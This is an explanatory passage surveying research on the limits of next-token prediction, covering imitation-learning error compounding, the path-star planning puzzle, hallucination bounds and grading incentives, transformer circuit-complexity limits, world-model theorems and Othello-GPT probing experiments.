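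### When a copied driver leaves the road

In behaviour cloning, a small error can lead to a situation missing from the recordings, such as a car having drifted half a metre towards the kerb. Further errors are more likely in such situations.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a number on the danger in 2010. Let ε be the probability that the imitator picks the wrong action in situations the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, one error spoils every step that follows. An error at the first step then costs T mistakes, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on. Each occurs with probability about ε, so the expected total is roughly εT²/2. The formal bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate, is

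J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost and no single step costs more than 1. For a drive of 100 steps with ε = 0.1%, isolated errors would add up to 0.1 mistakes on average, while the worst-case sum is about 5. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples that sum. Ross and colleagues note that some problems really do show this quadratic growth.

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), trains the imitator on situations it gets itself into. The imitator first learns from the expert's recordings. It then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these examples to the old ones, retrain, and repeat. The penalty shrinks from T²ε to about uTε, where u is the most damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back to the middle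 of the lane within a few steps, u is small and the damage grows only in proportion to T. If the wrong action sends the car off a bridge, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than T²ε.

Reinforcement learning gives language models a related benefit, since their own mistakes become part of the training.

Even without such training, language models may escape the quadratic penalty. The classic analysis counts wrong actions, whereas next-token training uses the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that this logarithmic loss removes the extra penalty for length if the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking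 robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

No finite model represents all human text exactly, however. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when exact representation is impossible. They ask for a guarantee of the form

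D²(learned, true) ≤ C · D²(best available, true) + sampling error

where D measures the distance between two probability distributions over whole sequences. They proved that for any objective that adds up losses token by token, C must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence in the worst case. Another method keeps C constant, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. A larger model can still reduce the distance to the best available model, so scale helps here even though the factor C comes from the design of the objective.

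Errors can accumulate faster in robots because their actions are continuous, and a steering angle, unlike a word, is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances naturally die away. This can happen because the recorded demonstrations may fit two different systems, and an action that steadies one will destabilise the other. More training on the same kind of demonstration doesn't help.

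Roboticists already use some techniques that can avoid this problem. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, an imitator that produced actions by removing noise did better than simple behaviour cloning, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Recordings that cover a wide enough spread of situations also limit the error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the combination of action sequences and deliberately varied demonstrations. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from a fixed set of expert recordings can rule out exponential error.

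An imitator can also fail because it has learned the wrong cause, which Pim de Haan and colleagues called causal confusion in a 2019 paper. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the model may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian ahead. Such a model does well on held-out recordings, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking, but on the road it never starts to brake, so the light never comes on. Giving the model more information made it worse, and more recordings from the same car would preserve the false connection. De Haan and colleagues fixed the problem by querying the expert or letting the model act, either of which can distinguish the light from the reason for braking.

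### A planning task that next-token training fails

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a similar shortcut in next-token training itself. They point out that LeCun's formula assumes a model that is nearly always right about the next token, but doesn't establish whether training produces one. They designed a small puzzle on which training fails to produce such a model.

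The puzzle uses a path-star graph, which has a central node and d arms of equal length. For example, a graph with centre 12 might have three arms:

- 12 → 5 → 31 → 8
- 12 → 40 → 17 → 22
- 12 → 9 → 3 → 26

The model receives the nine connections in random order, together with the start (12) and the goal (22). It has to write the path 12, 40, 17, 22. The path is easy to find by working backwards from 22. The node before 22 is 17, the node before that is 40, and 40 is connected to the centre, 12.

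Training doesn't lead the model to this method, because it uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the true previous tokens rather than its own output. When it predicts 17, it already sees the correct 40, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 40 and copy the other end. It can get 22 from 17 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

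The cheat doesn't work for 40, the one token that requires looking ahead, because three connections begin with 12. Once the model has learned to copy its way along an arm, the other tokens have almost no loss left, and it learns nothing more from them. It then has to learn the whole backward search from the first choice alone, with no signal for partial progress. If it gets two of three backward lookups right, it still ends up on an arbitrary arm and scores no better than a guess. With c possible operations for each of l lookups, there are cˡ combinations, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the learner has to search through them blindly.

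In their experiments, GPT-2 and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, learned 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy stayed near 1/d, which is 50% for two arms and 20% for five. To confirm the cause, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first node. In nearly all settings, the models followed that node's arm to its end, even when it was the wrong arm.

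Two changes to the training removed the problem at least some of the time. When the models had to write the path from the goal back to the centre, even small ones solved the puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the true previous tokens so that the models had to predict the whole path from the graph. That worked on some of the easier graphs, but on many others the models couldn't fit the training data.

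Bachmann and Nagarajan add that no checker or backtracking procedure could recover a plan from a model that never learned one. That claim is too strong for this puzzle, because a program that rejects wrong paths would let a guessing model find the right one of five arms within five tries. The claim fits longer plans better, since ten successive choices among five options give almost ten million combinations.

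### The dispute over the cause

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund challenged the conclusion that next-token prediction causes the failure. He confirmed the failure, then trained models to write only the first node of the path. This removed the cheat, because there were no later tokens to copy, but the models still failed. The result is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, because the model still has only one token to learn from, but it does mean that the cheat is not what makes the first choice hard.

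The random order of the connections mattered a great deal. When Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and put the question before the graph, the models solved every size he tried. A standard language model passes information only forwards through the text, so it has difficulty assembling an arm from scattered connections. A network that passed information between all tokens in both directions learned the original puzzle far more reliably when its training included extra examples that paired the same graph with different goals.

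A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got standard language models to learn small path-star graphs with ordinary teacher forcing. Several different changes worked, such as hiding some of the previous tokens, choosing goals partway along an arm, or mixing arms of different lengths. Each gives the model easier versions of the problem, so it can learn to look back one node, then two, then three. All these changes stopped working as the graphs grew. Frydenlund also found that models could fail to reconstruct an arm even when they had already identified which one to follow, and he concludes that the difficulty lies in assembling the graph more than in planning.

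*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still attributes the failure to optimisation under next-token prediction, because a transformer can learn the puzzle when it has to predict several tokens. The two explanations are compatible, because next-token prediction supplies too little information about the first choice, and either a different objective or better examples can supply more.

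In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far scale helps. They asked the models only for the first node and did not let them write down any reasoning. They trained each model on arms of a single length, so it could not build up from easier cases.

A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look ahead three steps. The vastly larger GPT-4o reached five after the same kind of training. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that outsiders could not fine-tune, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. Larger models handled graphs with many more arms but looked only slightly further ahead. Models trained to write out the backward search needed only 20 training updates to solve graphs that required twenty steps.

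The models' main difficulty was discovering a search strategy during training. Models that had learned a shallower search could apply it to graphs up to eight steps deep, although they had learned nothing from direct training at six to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. The limit on silent planning in this puzzle therefore looks like a design limit in the strict sense, because adding parameters barely raises it, while different data or written reasoning removes it. This finding is less relevant to models that reason in writing before they answer, as current leading models normally do.

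Ordinary language also gives a model more help with planning than a star graph, whose nodes are arbitrary numbers. Choosing correctly between "a" and "an", for example, requires some idea of the next word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested models on choices like this and found that larger models planned ahead, while small ones did not, even though they often produced the expected word once they had the right article. Models may plan only a short distance ahead, however. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), researchers tried to read upcoming tokens from a model's internal state while it reasoned. For the next two positions, their top five guesses included the true token more than half the time, but they could predict much further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern.

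### Training models to look further ahead

Multi-token prediction changes the objective directly. From the same preceding text, the model predicts the next k tokens, and training averages the losses:

loss = −(1/k) · Σ log pₘ(tᵢ₊ₘ | t₁ … tᵢ), for m = 1 to k

Developers can discard the extra predictions after training, so the model still writes one token at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when it appeared in 2024, used a version of this method.

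Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested multi-token prediction on star graphs with two arms. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they added. When the model was trained to predict one extra token, it reached 100% with half a million examples. They explain this with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer. In a path of three nodes, the extra token is the goal, so predicting it teaches the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads there. The model thus learns to work backwards from the goal without being trained on reversed paths.

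Multi-token training has benefits beyond blocking the Clever Hans cheat. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every step, where copying from the previous node is not enough. On these trees, ordinary training did improve with more data, but multi-token training usually remained ahead. On 3-SAT, where a solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% with seven-token prediction. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

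Multi-token prediction also has limits. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved them perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model trained to predict its own next internal state solved close to 100% of star graphs at every size tested, up to seven arms of length seven. The same researchers found that several multi-token methods made models worse at predicting the next word of children's stories, so looking further ahead can reduce fluency.

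Another approach lets the model look ahead while it writes. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to pause at selected points and feed their internal states back in for several steps before choosing a token. During training, each of these hidden steps has to predict one of the upcoming tokens. This might help in Sudoku, for example, where an empty cell may seem to allow either 1 or 3 until the player notices that a later cell in the row can only be 3.

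With look-ahead training, accuracy on full 9×9 Sudoku rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. Models given the same number of extra tokens without that training stayed at 12.5%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. On mazes, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

Training a model to predict further ahead can make it less accurate about how one state leads to another. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. With ordinary next-step training, the model learned only the connections it had seen. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a connection from A to D that did not exist, because C and D both lead to E. A route planner with this flaw could get the destination right but send a driver down a street that doesn't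 exist. Zhong and colleagues reduced such shortcuts in larger models by also training the predicted internal states to match the states the model actually reaches.

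## Theorems on false statements, fixed depth and world models

A language model can go wrong in a single short sentence, before errors can accumulate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and several theorems give a minimum rate at which pre-training produces them. Other theorems show limits on what a transformer can work out before it writes anything, and one proves that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its environment works.

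### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that pre-training pushes models towards false statements even if every training document is true. They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday, which nobody can deduce from other facts. Each document contains at most one of them, and the n training documents are independent draws from the same source. The model then writes statements of its own, without a prompt. With a probability of at least 99%,

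hallucination rate ≥ M − Mis − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false. M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. F is the number of true statements of this kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. Because H is much larger than F and n is large, the last two terms are usually negligible.

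Mis is the model's miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a particular probability are, on average, produced by the source with that same probability. Pre-training moves a model towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model can lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

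M estimates how much the training data left out. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample occur only once, the chance that the next item will be new is about one in five.

In the proof, a calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly the same total probability as they have at the source, which is about M. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the model has no basis for giving the true ones more probability. Nearly all of the probability on unseen statements therefore falls on false ones.

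The bound does not cover facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, or facts that appear many times in the data. More data may not help much with arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of the entries appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows.

The result also doesn't depend on transformers or on writing one token at a time. A document's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the same bound would apply to a system that produced whole documents at once and fitted the data equally well. Giving up autoregressive generation, as LeCun recommends, would not remove this source of error.

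### Generating valid statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of error, to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They published a revised version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their idea is to compare writing with a yes-or-no test of whether a text is valid. Half the items in the test are valid texts from the training source, and half are random picks from a set of plausible errors. Any language model can take the test if it accepts exactly those texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

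err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_test is the share of test items it classifies wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The term δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability at the source.

The bound follows from the two ways the model can misclassify a text. If the model accepts an error, it gave that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error's weight in the test is 1/(2|E|). Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_test. If the model rejects valid texts, calibration still requires it to give the whole rejected group its true total probability. The valid texts in that group can hold at most |V|/|E| of this probability, so errors must hold the rest.

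Suppose users ask a pre-trained model for people's birthdays, and the training text always gives a date. The model has seen the birthday in 80% of the questions and answers those correctly. In the other 20%, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the correct one. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the valid items, or 10% of the whole test. The bound is twice this rate, minus |V|/|E| and δ. With prompts, |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers to a question (the right date and "I don't know") divided by the number of wrong ones, or 2/364. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero and the bound is 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%.

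A developer cannot count the birthdays missing from the data but can count those that appear once. For this purpose Kalai and colleagues prove a version in which the error rate is at least

sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them whose question appears with an answer only once. With 100 million examples, a share of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum is 18.0%. They also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most 20.1%, so the bound can hardly be improved.

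The comparison with classification also shows that a model can make errors because it cannot represent the right rule. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. A longer context removes this simple design limit.

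The same cause may explain why models invent book and article references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The bound on one-off facts doesn't predict these errors, because most titles appear several times in the training data.

### How abstaining escapes the bound

In the birthday example, a model could answer the questions it has seen and write "I don't know" to the others. It would make no errors, but it would abstain a fifth of the time where the training text never does. This would make it miscalibrated by 20 percentage points, enough to cancel the 20% in the formula. The theorem shows that imitating the text closely conflicts with never stating a falsehood, and a developer can resolve the conflict by letting the model imitate the text less closely. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent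 with this: the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pre-trained models. Their trivial counterexample to broader claims is a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Adding abstentions to the pre-training text would not be enough, because the model would learn how often writers decline to answer, when it needs to decline the questions it lacks the information to answer.

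Miscalibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied models that give some probability to statements outside their training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, such a model hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone cannot prevent this. Abstaining prevents hallucination because it adds no new claim. The assumption about unseen statements is strong because it excludes everything a model could infer. The result therefore doesn't apply to a model that works out a new sum or applies a known rule to a new patient.

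A system that always abstains never hallucinates but is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how large a class of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly without ever stating a falsehood. False statements about arbitrary facts reflect a design limit of pre-training, and a different objective can reduce them. Whether post-training reduces them depends on what it rewards.

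### Why grading works against abstention

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, which favours systems that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters wrong, and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

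Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting L points for a wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. A model with probability c of being right would then score c − (1 − c)L points on average by answering, so it should answer only if c is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

To test the effect of the scoring, they applied a simple safeguard to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the average score per question when the question didn't mention a penalty.

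| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at penalty 1 without safeguard | Score at penalty 1 with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when each error lost a point. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject it. When the questions did state the penalty, the models abstained more often as it rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

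This experiment shows that the usual scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much of the remaining hallucination in deployed models is due to scoring. Web search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but the incentive to guess remains wherever the search fails. Users also rarely state how serious an error would be for them, which varies greatly. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift.

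### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some answers follow entirely from the prompt but take many steps to work out. Suppose five cups hold five different balls, and a prompt lists n swaps of two cups each. A person can find the final arrangement by following the swaps one at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately must find it in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

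*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that everything a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰, provided the number of bits in each of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers of gates, whatever n is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1.

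The proof translates the network into such a circuit. Attention, the main operation that involves the whole input, computes weighted averages over all the earlier tokens. Circuits with majority gates can add n numbers, multiply and divide in a fixed number of layers. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a block of fixed depth, and because the number of blocks is fixed, the whole circuit has fixed depth too. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical network uses.

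Transformers have this limit because they process all positions of a text in parallel, which also makes training on trillions of tokens affordable. Adding parameters without adding layers doesn't remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits in any other architecture that developers can scale up in the same way.

However, the theorem is about inputs of growing length and implies nothing about a particular list of ten swaps. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. A deep enough network can therefore handle a list of any fixed length, and only tests can establish how long a list a given model can handle.

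### Which conclusions rest on unproved assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single pass stays within TC⁰. The cup problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of n. Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If they are, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the cups for lists of every length.

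A similar assumption supports the claim that a single pass cannot solve every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by some power of n. TC⁰ is contained in NC¹, which is contained in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of n. L is contained in P.

Several old questions about such classes were settled in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI proved that L = RL = BPL, which means that random choices don't let a computer with so little memory solve any more problems. Lance Fortnow discusses the proof in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). In November, Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ or P, so the conclusions about cups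 and about P remain conditional.

One limit on a single pass holds without any assumption. A classical theorem shows that L is smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a power of n. Since TC⁰ lies inside L, a single pass cannot solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, such as finding the winner from any position in the board game Hex on boards of every size. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, so this limit gives little support to criticism of transformers.

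### How written reasoning lifts the limit

A chain of thought removes the fixed limit on sequential steps because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap, so each new arrangement takes one easy step.

Merrill and Sabharwal analysed this case in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The model's power depends on how many steps it may write. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers can solve exactly the problems in P when the number of steps is bounded by a power of n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that with no bound on the steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

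The proofs construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, using the text it generates as the machine's memory. A Turing machine has an internal state and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up the earlier head movements to find the head's current position, looks up the last symbol written there, and applies the machine's rule.

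These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that a trained model carries out each step correctly. In the star-graph puzzle, for example, a network that could represent the solution failed to learn it from ordinary next-token training.

In the 2026 tests of that puzzle by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, models looked only a few steps ahead unless they wrote out the search. Writing out the steps can also help with everyday tasks. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", with no commentary, and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The main difficulty here is probably tokenization rather than depth, since the software splits the word into tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the letters. Writing out the letters solves that problem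 too.

### Competent agents must encode a world model

The results on depth concern what a network can compute, regardless of what it has learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves from what an agent can achieve that it must have learned how its environment behaves. This result bears directly on the dispute between LeCun, who wants developers to build world models explicitly, and those who expect training on tasks to be enough.

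The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern the environment never change. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer.

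The agent must be competent at all these goals. For each of them, its probability of success must be at least (1 − f) times the best that any agent could achieve. Then anyone who can observe its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

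The proof extracts the estimate by having the agent choose between two goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and a robot can aim for it to open either at most k times in the next 100 pushes or more than k times. A competent robot picks "more" when k is 20 and "at most" when k is 40. It switches near k = 30, so we can infer from its choices that the probability is about 30%, even if its software contains no such number.

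For an agent with f = 10% and a transition that happens half the time, the possible error is 7.5 percentage points for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.75 points for goals with 10,001. The theorem covers rare events less well, which is a serious gap for high-stakes use. If an action causes an accident once in a hundred times, the possible error with 101 sub-goals is 1.5 points, more than the probability of the accident itself, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard without having learned that the accident ever happens.

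Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's condition because they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem has an exception for goals that the agent must achieve with its very next action. To open a door now, a robot only needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%, so one can't work out the probabilities from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent with only such goals need not have learned any transition probability.

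The result makes it hard to argue that a system could be competent at a wide range of long tasks without any world model. It doesn't establish that any existing system is that competent. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it or keeps the kind of explicit, updatable record Marcus asks for. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which is rarely true on a road or a hospital ward. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that see only part of their environment.

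Another limitation is that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, because its predictions are the same either way. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment does require causal knowledge. The driving model that learned to brake when the dashboard light was on lacked this knowledge.

### Belief states in next-token predictors

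Next-token training is also short-sighted, because the loss scores one token at a time. But the model must output probabilities rather than a choice, and good probabilities may require it to track something it never observes.

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn and reports "fine" or "fault" after every shift. A sound machine reports a fault 10% of the time and a worn one 50%. If the machine has a 20% chance of being worn, the probability of a fault report is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%. After one fault report, the chance that the machine is worn rises to 0.10/0.18, or 56%, and the probability of another fault report rises to 32%. To predict the reports well, an observer has to update the chance that the machine is worn, despite seeing only "fine" or "fault". A belief state is the set of probabilities an observer should assign to the hidden states (here, sound and worn), given everything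 seen so far.

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for belief states inside transformers trained only to predict the next token. One of their data sources had three hidden states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Every new token moves the point, and the theory predicts that all the points form a particular fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

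After training, the researchers recorded the vectors that pass between the network's blocks and fitted a linear map from these vectors to the triangle. The resulting points closely resembled the predicted fractal. A linear map can only rotate, stretch, shift or flatten the arrangement already in the vectors, so the network must have learned this pattern, even though it was trained only on tokens and never received the hidden states.

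This is good evidence against the claim that next-token prediction can learn only surface patterns in its data. But the source was very small, and the researchers knew its exact rules, which nobody does for human text. Training also rewards a network for tracking hidden states only as far as this helps prediction. A network that has learned part of the structure can predict most tokens well. In some experiments where the true world was known, transformers did this without a coherent model of it.

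## Experiments that train transformers on a known world

Researchers generate sequences from a small world, such as a board game, a street map or a solar system, and train a transformer from scratch to predict the next token. Because they know the world's rules, they can test whether the transformer has learned them or has found some other way to predict well.

### Three ways to test for a world model

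Suppose a network has learned to predict moves in a board game from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board.

Probing tests whether the network's internal vectors encode the state of the board. Researchers record these vectors, as in the belief-state experiment, and train a much smaller model, the probe, to predict from them whether a given square is empty, black or white. If the probe is accurate on new games, the vectors contain that information. However, the network may not use it, and a powerful probe might itself be computing the board from a record of the moves in the vectors.

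Intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers alter the vectors until the probe classifies a white square as black, then let the network continue. If it then predicts moves that are legal on the altered board, its predictions depend on the part of its activity that was changed.

Researchers can also test how a network handles new tasks, without examining its internals. They might force it off its route, or give it a few examples of a new problem in the same world. A driver who knows a city can find a way around a closed street, and a network with a world model of the city should be able to do the same.

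These tests can give conflicting results, partly because the term "world model" also has a weaker sense. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies transformers trained on several versions of one game's rules, researchers who look inside networks use the term for any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. A network can have such a representation and still fail at new tasks.

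### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network was given no explicit information that the tokens stood for squares or that C4 lies next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on games that never opened with C5,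 one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the full range of games was 0.02%.

They then probed the network. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of a vector's entries, got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network and about 26% on the untrained one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe like this might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. The result for the untrained network makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, since training may only have put the moves into a form that is easier for the probe to use.

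The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the network's representation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 for the unaltered predictions. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network could not have memorised the right answers. On those boards, the predictions averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

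Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. The network labels them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the labels swap after every move. With these labels, a linear probe read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding a single vector to the network's activity was enough to flip a disc, and left only 0.10 errors per position. A linear probe can do very little computing, so this largely answers the objection to the earlier probe.

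One could also guess many squares correctly without tracking which discs have flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the linear probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. The probe scored 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the network does keep track of the flips.

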